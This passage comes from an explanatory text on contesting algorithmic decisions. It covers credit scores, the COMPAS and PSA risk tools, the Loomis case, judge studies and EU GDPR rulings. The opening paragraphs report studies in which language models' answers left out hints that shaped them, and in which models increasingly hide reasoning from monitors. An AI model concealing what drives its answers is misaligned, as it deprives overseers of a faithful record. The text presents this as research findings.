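The reasoning referred to the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in about 33%. The 88% figure may overstate how often models disclosed the hint's influence, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. A judge who received a model's recommendation without the reasoning would be in the same position as someone who read only the answer.

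A court could run a similar test on the young man's file by asking a language model for a recommendation many times with his age given as 21, then many times with it given as 30. If the model recommended detention much more often for the 21-year-old but its reasoning never mentioned age, the reasoning would be leaving out a factor that affected the recommendation. But the court would have to suspect age first. Tests with planted hints work because the researchers already know what to look for.

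Written reasoning may also be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If that continues, more capable models will probably leave out more of their reasoning. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so people who oversee these systems still need to read it, but they shouldn't treat it as complete.

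### Three standards for the same decision

Suppose an explanation is perfectly faithful. A refused applicant still has to work out whether the refusal was a mistake, and that depends on what the bank was trying to do. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims and distinguish three things:

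Normatively correct decision: lend if y = 1

Epistemically correct decision: lend if p(x) > τ

Actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The true probability that someone with her records x would repay is p(x), and τ is the bank's threshold. The bank knows neither y nor p(x), so it uses a model's estimate p̂ and the records it has on file, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

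A hypothetical bank lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. One applicant would repay, as would 85% of people with her true records, but the bank's file wrongly lists an extra default, so its model estimates her chance at 74%. Refusing her is both normatively and epistemically wrong. A second applicant would also repay, but only 70% of people with his records would, and the model correctly estimates his chance at 70%. Refusing him is epistemically correct but normatively wrong, a kind of mistake the bank accepted when it chose its threshold.

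Freiesleben and colleagues want to know what evidence would oblige a bank to reverse a refusal without changing its standards, so "correct" here doesn't mean fair. Either applicant could argue that 80% is too strict or that a bank shouldn't consider where people live, but those would be objections to the standards.

### Why an odd explanation may reveal someone else's mistake

People often suspect a mistake when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the German credit data. It rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. In LIME's explanation, too, asking for more improved the applicant's chances. The researchers had deliberately let this model become too complex, and it was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the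 time.

Two applicants who differ by 38 marks should presumably get the same decision, so if the model refuses the first and approves the second, it must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the second. The explanation therefore shows that one of the decisions is wrong, but not whether the first applicant was wrongly refused.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with an invented model. In this example, the bank lends to anyone whose true chance of repaying, x, is above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. These are some of the results:

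| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Bank's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Lend | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Lend | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

A counterfactual could tell the applicant at 0.20 that she would have got the loan at 0.26. The two cases are almost the same, as she might reasonably complain, but the bank should have refused both.

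For the applicant at 0.60, LIME would show that the model's estimate falls as the chance of repaying rises. This is a fault, but the estimates are still high enough that everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 correctly gets a loan.

Anchors, a third method, look for a condition under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. For the applicant at 0.55, the condition could be that the chance of repaying is between 0.25 and 0.75. That range includes the applicant at 0.55, who should get a loan, along with people who shouldn't, such as the one at 0.49.

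The argument about anchors is weaker than the other two. If a sound rule said that people with the applicant's savings should get a loan, the bank would be wrong to refuse her. The invented example avoids this problem because the model breaks a rule about refusing anyone below 0.5, and the applicant is at 0.55. But someone covered by a sound rule could show the mistake from the rule and the refusal alone, so she wouldn't need the anchor either.

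### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can give a bank reason, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One is a wrong entry in the file. In the earlier example, the applicant shows that the bank has recorded one default too many. With the right number, the model estimates her chance of repaying at 83%, above the threshold. The bank could object only by disputing the correction or doubting its own model. To find such mistakes, people need to see the data the bank used and try corrected values in the model.

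Another is disagreement between equally good models, which the researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, with different random starting points, and they perform about equally well. For one applicant whose file is correct, 40 of them would lend and 60 would refuse. Whichever decision is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

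That minimum can understate how strong a complaint is. If 90 of 100 models would approve the loan and the bank happened to pick one of the ten that would refuse it, the minimum chance of error is only 10%, because the formula always uses the smaller group. But this applicant has more reason to complain than the first. The figure would be a good reason for a person to review the case, but it can't prove that a particular refusal was wrong, since even a large majority of models may share a mistake.

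The third kind, overruling evidence, is a relevant fact that the model never considered. The applicant with a 70% chance of repaying might show the bank a signed contract for a permanent job. If 88% of people with his records and such a contract repay, the bank should lend to him. More facts can't make an ideal predictor's decisions worse on average, so a bank that ignores the contract is likely to make avoidable mistakes.

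In practice, the bank may have no data on people with such contracts, so he would have to persuade an employee that the contract matters. The judge faces the same problem with the mother's promise to drive her son to court. Even good evidence can't make a prediction certain, since a man whose records all suggest he will default might win the lottery and repay.

### When a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision

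In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard. They ask whether an explanation gives someone grounds to demand a review, which requires only a serious possibility of error. The German applicant might meet this standard, because a difference of 38 marks is a good reason to ask the bank to check, even though it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

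Advice that works for recourse often fails for contestation. Someone seeking recourse needs to know what she can change before she applies again, but the most useful facts for contesting a decision are often ones she can't change, such as her race or age. The institution also has less reason to help her contest it, because it may not want her to find its mistake.

Counterfactuals help most with discrimination. If an employer's system would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had he been white and otherwise identical, that is evidence about his own case, and he doesn't have to show that he was the best candidate. Freiesleben and colleagues' objection doesn't apply, because his complaint is that the system used a forbidden reason. But the test can miss discrimination through a substitute for race, such as a postcode, because the postcode stays the same when only race is changed.

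Checking for discrimination may also take many counterfactuals. A system might reject an applicant who is neither white nor male, and still reject her if only one of those facts changed, but accept her if both did. If an employer mustn't use three characteristics, and each has only one alternative, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten characteristics there are 1,023.

Counterfactuals can also show that a generally sound pattern doesn't apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have given a different answer if he ate meat. The link between diet and fatigue makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much. If he knows enough about iron, fatigue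 and his own illness, he can argue that the model is probably wrong about him.

One output usually has many true counterfactuals, and the institution can choose which one to give. The court could tell the young man that he would have scored 3 points if his record showed no missed date. He knows he never missed one, so he would discover the clerk's mistake. The court could instead tell him that he would have scored 3 points if he were 23, which is equally true but would not help him find the mistake.

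Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put their own questions to the model. Institutions would have to limit the number of questions, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or learn private information. People would also need help to choose good questions. Kyle Behm, the rejected job applicant, knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have thought to ask whether the personality test was the reason he was rejected. A case worker who had handled similar complaints could have suggested that question. Providing this help would cost more than an automatic explanation, and Huang and Grote do not say how much it is reasonable to spend.

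For mistakes in the data, they recommend the simpler step of asking people to check their information before a decision is made. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts. A counterfactual explanation might mention her debts, but it might instead mention her job, which would not reveal the mistake. If the bank asked her to check her file before it decided, she could correct the figure without needing an explanation.

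## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

A bail court could ask defendants to check their records before a tool scores them, but the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give the score. American courts have dealt with this problem for years. Judges see risk scores when they set bail or choose a sentence, and parole boards see them when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Probation and parole departments used the tools first, mainly to plan supervision and treatment, and courts later adopted them for decisions with other aims.

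### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool with a published formula. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), the formula uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether he had a pending charge, and seven measures of his criminal history. It turns them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags defendants at high risk of arrest for a violent crime.

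A separate chart then converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release with one phone call a month. Local judges, prosecutors and public defenders agree on the chart, so two defendants with the same scores can get different recommendations in different counties. In New Jersey, a murder charge leads to a recommendation against release whatever the scores. A defendant would need to see the chart as well as the formula to object to how his county weighs wrongful detention against wrongful release.

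COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses more than 130 inputs from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its report shows three risks as bars on a scale from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime. A separate section identifies needs such as housing or drug treatment. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, keeps the weights secret.

Even a judge who knows the formula may misread the score. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, complain that many tools give judges a label such as "high risk" instead of a probability. In experiments, mock jurors who saw such labels greatly overestimated the probabilities behind them. Many tools also count an arrest for a minor offence the same as an arrest for a serious one. Moore and colleagues want each tool to state how much risk there is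 and of what, and to warn the judge when its data include few similar defendants.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known legal challenge to a risk score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

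The judge received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS risk scores, all three of which were high. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether anyone went to prison or for how long. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

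Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Because the formula was a trade secret, he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account and that it describes groups of people, when he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case.

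The court answered the trade secret objection by saying that Loomis could see what had gone into the score. His report listed 21 questions and his recorded answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected any wrong answers or used other evidence to argue that the score was too high. In earlier cases, courts had ruled for defendants who never saw the reports that judges used against them, but Loomis and his judge had the same document.

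This is a good answer to someone whose record contains another man's arrest, but a poor one to someone who thinks the formula is wrong. Loomis could not find out how much weight COMPAS gave each of his answers or which people it had compared him with. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know either. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population. The two sides disagreed even about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers thought it only compared men with other men. The court allowed the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the predictions more accurate.

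The court upheld the sentence without dissent but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score when identifying low-risk offenders to keep out of prison or setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own.

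Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
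- its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update this list as new research appeared.

These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge had cited the score while ruling out probation, which comes close to using it to decide on prison. The supreme court was satisfied because the judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test that, and a judge might sincerely believe it and be mistaken. The warnings are also of limited help, because a judge who learns that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know whether a particular score is too high, or by how much.

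Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote in her own opinion that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the tool, then repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Abrahamson would have required judges who consider such a tool to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record.

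### Later courts and legislatures

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. The federal government had opposed the appeal but conceded that a secret algorithm might violate due process in other circumstances, for instance if a defendant couldn't see the facts entered about him or if the score set a presumptive prison term. That year, the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled for the defendant in *State v. Walls* because the trial court had refused to show him his full risk assessment, so he couldn't challenge the information used to set his probation conditions.

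State legislatures have mostly accepted the tools. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and Washington required the same whenever an assessment was available. How much defendants can learn about their scores depends on the state. Idaho limits secrecy more than Wisconsin does. A 2019 Idaho law opened the records behind the state's bail tools to public inspection, gave defendants access to the calculations behind their own scores, and barred companies from withholding this information as a trade secret in a criminal case. California passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessment, but voters overturned it in a 2020 referendum. According to Moore and colleagues, California now requires an audit of its bail tools every three years.

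### A wrong answer on the form

In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a strong record of rehabilitation and a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler later reported that Rodríguez had found a mistake on his form, in an answer about his disciplinary record. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis could have spotted wrong answers in the same way. But the weights were secret, so Rodríguez couldn't show the board how much the mistake had raised his score. He won release at a later hearing.

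With a points table, he could have worked out for himself how much the mistake changed his score. Officials could also have shown him this without revealing the formula, by correcting the answer, running COMPAS again and comparing the two scores. But someone who thought that COMPAS gave disciplinary problems too much weight would have needed to know the weights.

### Risk and deserved punishment

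Even with a perfect prediction of future crimes, a judge couldn't decide how long a sentence should be from that prediction alone. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin lists four purposes of sentencing: deterring others, rehabilitating the offender, giving him the punishment he deserves, and keeping him away from the public. A risk score helps with rehabilitation and public protection, but it has little bearing on what someone deserves for a crime he has already committed.

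Suppose two men commit identical burglaries, but one has a 20% risk of reoffending and the other 60%. A judge who considers only what they deserve would give them the same sentence, while a judge who wants to protect the public might give the riskier man a longer one. The Wisconsin judgment quotes scholars who would let risk influence a sentence only within limits, so that no one serves "more time than they morally deserve".

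A fact that raises a risk score can also be a reason for leniency. The young man in the bail example is 21, and people his age are more likely than older people to get into trouble again, so a risk tool adds points for his age. But many judges treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they think young people are less to blame for what they do. A judge who saw only a high score might punish him more because of his age, which she would otherwise have counted in his favour. An explanation that listed his age as a factor would let her notice the conflict.

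Other inputs are disputed because people can't control them or because they are linked to race. In 2014, Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned against basing sentences on education, social background or neighbourhood. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high COMPAS score for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones, a finding that Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, disputes.

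The PSA leaves out race and gender, but its scores can still reflect bias in policing. Most of its inputs come from criminal records, which partly reflect where police patrol and whom they arrest.

Bracanovic (2026), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, uses Peter Singer's utilitarian philosophy to examine the objection that group statistics conflict with individual justice, and suggests that it may be unfounded. A utilitarian cares about a sentence's effects on everyone concerned, and past cases are the main evidence of those effects. Judges also generalise from past defendants when they call someone dangerous, usually without recording the comparison.

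### Should judges demand explanations?

The Wisconsin court gave judges warnings about a tool they couldn't examine. Deeks argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that judges should insist on explanations instead. Judges often have to justify their sentences, and they can hardly justify using a score they don't understand. They also risk reversal on appeal if the tool is flawed, and their courts lose credibility if they depend on unreliable advice. Defence lawyers will also press for explanations, which they need to challenge a score.

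Deeks thinks courts can work out case by case what judges and defendants each need to know, as they have done with many other legal standards. Courts could try different kinds of explanation and adjust their demands as the technology improves. A statute that fixed the requirements in advance would be more predictable but slower to adapt.

Even if a company's formula for risk scores is a trade secret, a judge can order the company to reveal it only to the people involved in the case and forbid them to pass it on. Deeks also suggests building a second, readable model that imitates the secret one, but any such imitation may be wrong about the defendant who is challenging his score.

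Deeks hopes that explanations would also make judges less inclined to accept a computer's recommendation automatically. Yacoby and colleagues tested something close to this by interviewing eight sitting judges from two states who already used the PSA and had spent an average of 16.4 years on the bench. Each judge thought aloud while deciding invented cases based on real ones. After making a decision, the judge saw a counterfactual explanation, for instance that the recommendation would have been stricter if the defendant had missed one more court date. The judge could then revise the decision.

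At first, the judges thought the defendant's record had really changed. One asked which of two contradictory versions was true. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them and kept their original decisions. Longer training for the last four judges made no difference. However, one judge said that if a small change moved the recommendation several steps, it would raise doubts about the tool, which is what the researchers had hoped the explanations would do.

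Yacoby and colleagues think legal training caused the confusion. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what a computer would have recommended for a defendant with a different past. In a real hearing, this mistake could lead a judge to jail someone because of an imaginary conviction. The study was small and used only one kind of explanation, and the judges might have done better with another, such as a points table. It still suggests that courts should test an explanation on judges before requiring it.

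### What judges do with scores

Studies of real cases show how much scores influence judges, but not how much explanations would. The most rigorous study took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of bail hearings. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it was essentially random whether a judge saw the PSA, because a court employee numbered the cases as they came in. Judges could release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail.

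Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the trial's interim data. They compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including in cases where the judge had not seen it:

| | PSA hidden from judge | PSA shown to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge was more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
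| Judge was stricter than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges agreed with the PSA about 70% of the time without seeing it, and showing it to them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of their agreement when they did see it was not due to its influence. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at about 25% in one group and 26% in the other.

It is harder to measure whether the decisions got better, because nobody knows how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment offers a way round this. Let G be the unknown share of all defendants who would behave well on a signature bond, R the share who received one and did behave well, and M the share who received one and did not. Cash bail was then unnecessary for a share G − R, and the total share of mistakes is

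E = M + (G − R)

Chance decided which cases were in which group, so G should be the same in both and cancels out when researchers compare them:

E(shown) − E(hidden) = [M(shown) − M(hidden)] − [R(shown) − R(hidden)]

Suppose judges gave signature bonds to 75 of every 100 defendants in each group. Without the PSA, 60 of the 75 behaved well (R) and 15 did not (M). With the PSA, 62 behaved well and 13 did not. R would rise by 2 and M would fall by 2, so judges who saw the PSA would make four fewer mistakes per 100 defendants.

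In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also estimated that if the county had simply followed the PSA, it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. These comparisons treat unnecessary bail as being as bad as a missed court date or a new violent crime, so a county that worried much more about missed court dates than unnecessary bail might judge the PSA less harshly.

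The judges may have done better because they knew things about each case that the PSA leaves out. But the results come from one county, and cash bail doesn't always lead to jail, since some defendants pay it. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would supply scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before officials heard the trial's final report.

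Scores had a clearer influence on sentencing in Virginia, which adopted them for felony cases. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. An earlier version reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

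Virginia had told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), the Harvard Data Science Initiative's summary of a talk by Stevenson. Stevenson and Doleac found no net fall in imprisonment and no detectable gain in public safety. This is weaker evidence than the Dane County trial because Virginia did not assign scores at random, but both suggest that a score does little good by itself when judges are free to weigh it as they like.

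Neither study varied how the scores were explained. The Dane County study compared judges who saw the PSA with judges who didn't, and the Virginia study examined the effect of adopting risk scores. The results therefore don't show whether better explanations would have helped judges use the scores well.

### Letting a program choose the sentence

If judges weaken the effect of good advice, a court could let a program set the sentence instead. Thomsen (2020) defends this idea in principle in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, arguing that a just sentence depends on many interacting factors and that people are bad at weighing many factors at once. A well-designed program would apply the same weights every time, without the biases of individual judges. If its sentences were more just than those of judges, courts would have a moral reason to use it unless a stronger reason counted against it.

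Thomsen wants people to write the program's rules from a theory of just punishment rather than have it learn from past sentences. A weather model can learn from records of when it rained, but court records contain only the sentences judges chose, and Thomsen thinks many of those were too harsh. Judges would still make many decisions, such as whether a case has mitigating circumstances, and prosecutors would still choose the charge.

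The obvious reply is that people disagree about the theory. Thomsen would deal with this by choosing the sentence with the highest expected moral value:

V(s) = p₁ × v₁(s) + p₂ × v₂(s) + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first theory is right, v₁(s) is how good sentence s is according to that theory, and so on. Suppose the designers give a 60% chance to a theory based on desert and 40% to one based on preventing crime, and each theory rates three possible sentences out of 10:

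| Sentence | Desert | Prevention | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 years | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 4 years | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

The program would choose three years, although neither theory rates that sentence highest. If the designers gave desert an 80% chance, it would choose two years, with a value of 8.4 against 7.8. Somebody has to choose those probabilities and put both theories on the same scale. An offender who serves an extra year because of that choice could reasonably ask who made it and why.

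Disagreement about theories of punishment also makes it hard to show that a program sentences better than a judge. *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* argues that any acceptable standard for comparing them requires an ethical theory of how to distribute punishment, and that no such theory is developed enough yet. Courts could still measure whether a program is more consistent than judges, but greater consistency wouldn't show that its sentences are better, since a program that gave every burglar ten years would be perfectly consistent.

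Some philosophers have another objection, which would apply even if a program sentenced as well as a judge who weighs every case herself. They argue that a sentence expresses the community's condemnation of a crime, and that a longer sentence expresses stronger condemnation. A judge who always follows the program has formed no view about how bad each crime was, so the condemnation isn't his. He could defend his decision to use the program, but he couldn't explain why a particular burglar deserved three years instead of two.

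On this view, the condemnation could come from the people who wrote the program, if they acted on the public's behalf and understood why it produced the sentences it did. A public agency that wrote and published its own rules might qualify. A company free to choose its own rules would not, and neither would the designers of a system that nobody could explain. This argument for understanding does not depend on catching errors. However, the two sets of sentences in the example are equally good, so we can't use it to judge how much condemnation is worth when they aren't. If the program were fairer, keeping the judge so that a person could do the condemning would mean that some people spent longer in prison than they should.

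Thomsen worries more about politics. Politicians can win votes by promising harsher punishment, a tendency criminologists call penal populism. A government that wants longer sentences has to get human judges to change thousands of separate decisions, but with a program it might only have to change a few numbers. Publishing those numbers would let voters see what the government had done, though it wouldn't help if they wanted harsher sentences. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that courts perhaps ought not to try it in practice.

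## What the law requires institutions to explain

Eric Loomis had to rely on a general guarantee of fair procedure. Someone who is refused a loan, a phone contract or a job can often use a more specific right, which legislators wrote with computers in mind. France adopted an early version in 1978, when it barred courts from basing any decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea from that law through a 1995 EU directive to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018.

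### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have a legal effect on someone or affect them about as seriously. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a similarly serious effect.

A company may still let a computer make a decision about someone if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. These safeguards help keep people in control, the third reason for demanding explanations.

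A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". But an employee who honestly tries to review every case may still accept the system's mistakes, as many people did in the experiments on overreliance.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the right to an explanation of an automated decision, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the decision's likely consequences for them. The right covers at least the decisions that fall under Article 22, so whether someone gets an explanation usually depends on whether a computer decided alone. That can be hard to determine when one company calculates a score and another uses it.

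Britain has loosened its version of these rules. Since February 2026, UK law has allowed institutions to make most automated decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they provide safeguards. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

### When a score is itself a decision

German banks and shops buy credit scores from SCHUFA, a company that holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv. Hubrig (2026) writes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that banks used to refer rejected applicants to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

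The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ended this in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two grounds for the ruling. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Second, people would otherwise have no protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

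If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose SCHUFA scores fall below a certain line, SCHUFA has in effect made the decision, even if a bank employee signs each letter. If the bank instead reads those 100 applicants' payslips and lends to 40 of them, the score is probably just one piece of evidence. The CJEU set no percentage, so courts have to decide the cases in between. They also have to decide whether such scoring is lawful. The CJEU sent the SCHUFA case back to the German court to rule on whether a national exemption allowed it, according to the law firm Michalsons.

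### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what a company must explain began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month. She had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that this puzzled her because her credit score was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

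The agency argued that its method of calculation was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes a provision that generally removed the right of access where an answer would endanger a business secret. An Austrian court nevertheless found that the agency had broken the GDPR. According to a CJEU press release, the agency had given CK no meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least no adequate reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing this finding didn't know what the agency had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

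In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

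Suppose the agency had scored CK on her age, her address and her payment record. It could write that it had applied a recognised statistical procedure to these data, but she still wouldn't know how it had used them. It could send her an equation with 40 coefficients, which she couldn't understand. Or it could explain that her clean payment record had raised her score, that it had given more weight to the above-average default rate among people of her age at her address, and that she would have passed at her previous address. With this last explanation, CK could check whether the agency had the right address and argue that her own payments should count for more than her neighbours'.

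Even that letter might not tell her why a good score wasn't good enough. If the operator had set an unusually high cutoff for new customers, only the operator could explain it.

The CJEU also ruled on trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't make a blanket exception for trade secrets, as Austria had done. Loomis would have been better off under this rule, because neither he nor the Wisconsin court saw the COMPAS weights. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

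### No refusal, no explanation

Since then, courts have had to decide whether people can ask for an explanation before a score has harmed them. In one Austrian case, a mail-order company looked up a man's score in 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information about it. A lower court ruled for him because shops could base automatic refusals on such scores. The agency objected that it shouldn't have to explain a score that might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to a decision. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's supreme administrative court, agreed with the agency because the possibility of harm was not enough and nobody had established that the company refused the man anything.

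Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the same view on 21 October 2026 but made harm much easier to prove. In the case, described in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had supplied about him over the previous year. The estimated chance that he would meet his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% across several requests from the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why.

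The court put the burden of proof on the man but lightened it because he couldn't see what went on inside the bank. He has to show that SCHUFA sent a company his score and that the company made an unfavourable decision about him at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was behind the decision unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a bank may refuse a man because he has just lost his job, but SCHUFA can find that out from the bank, its own customer, more easily than he can. Six regional appeal courts had required people to prove more.

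If the score did decide the matter, SCHUFA's letter did not explain enough. The letter listed types of data, such as past defaults and length of credit history, with ratings from "++" down to "–". The court held that SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at each rating and how it weighs the types of data against one another. It must also explain obvious discrepancies, such as scores that differ by a factor of ten. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges rejected the company's general claim that such an explanation would reveal its algorithm.

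SCHUFA formally won because the court in Dresden had ordered it to explain the scores without asking whether they had harmed the man. The case went back to that court, along with three others. The court must also examine the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the consumer's own information. If SCHUFA never passes that score on, it doesn't have to explain it.

The judgment also limits how far people can check whether a score is correct. The GDPR doesn't give people a right to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is. The man can find out that his address lowered his score, but SCHUFA doesn't have to show him that people at such addresses default more often. Pfitzer points to a new German provision on this, and a new section on scoring in Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026.

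Hubrig objects that people get an explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. The right helps people contest a decision but not plan for one. Someone who hopes to rent a flat next year, like Vaassen's student, needs to know what counts before applying. SCHUFA could reply that it now gives people this information through the new score it began introducing in spring 2026. The score is based on 12 criteria and SCHUFA presents it as more transparent, but vzbv has collected complaints that it, too, is hard to follow.

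### Suspended by an algorithm

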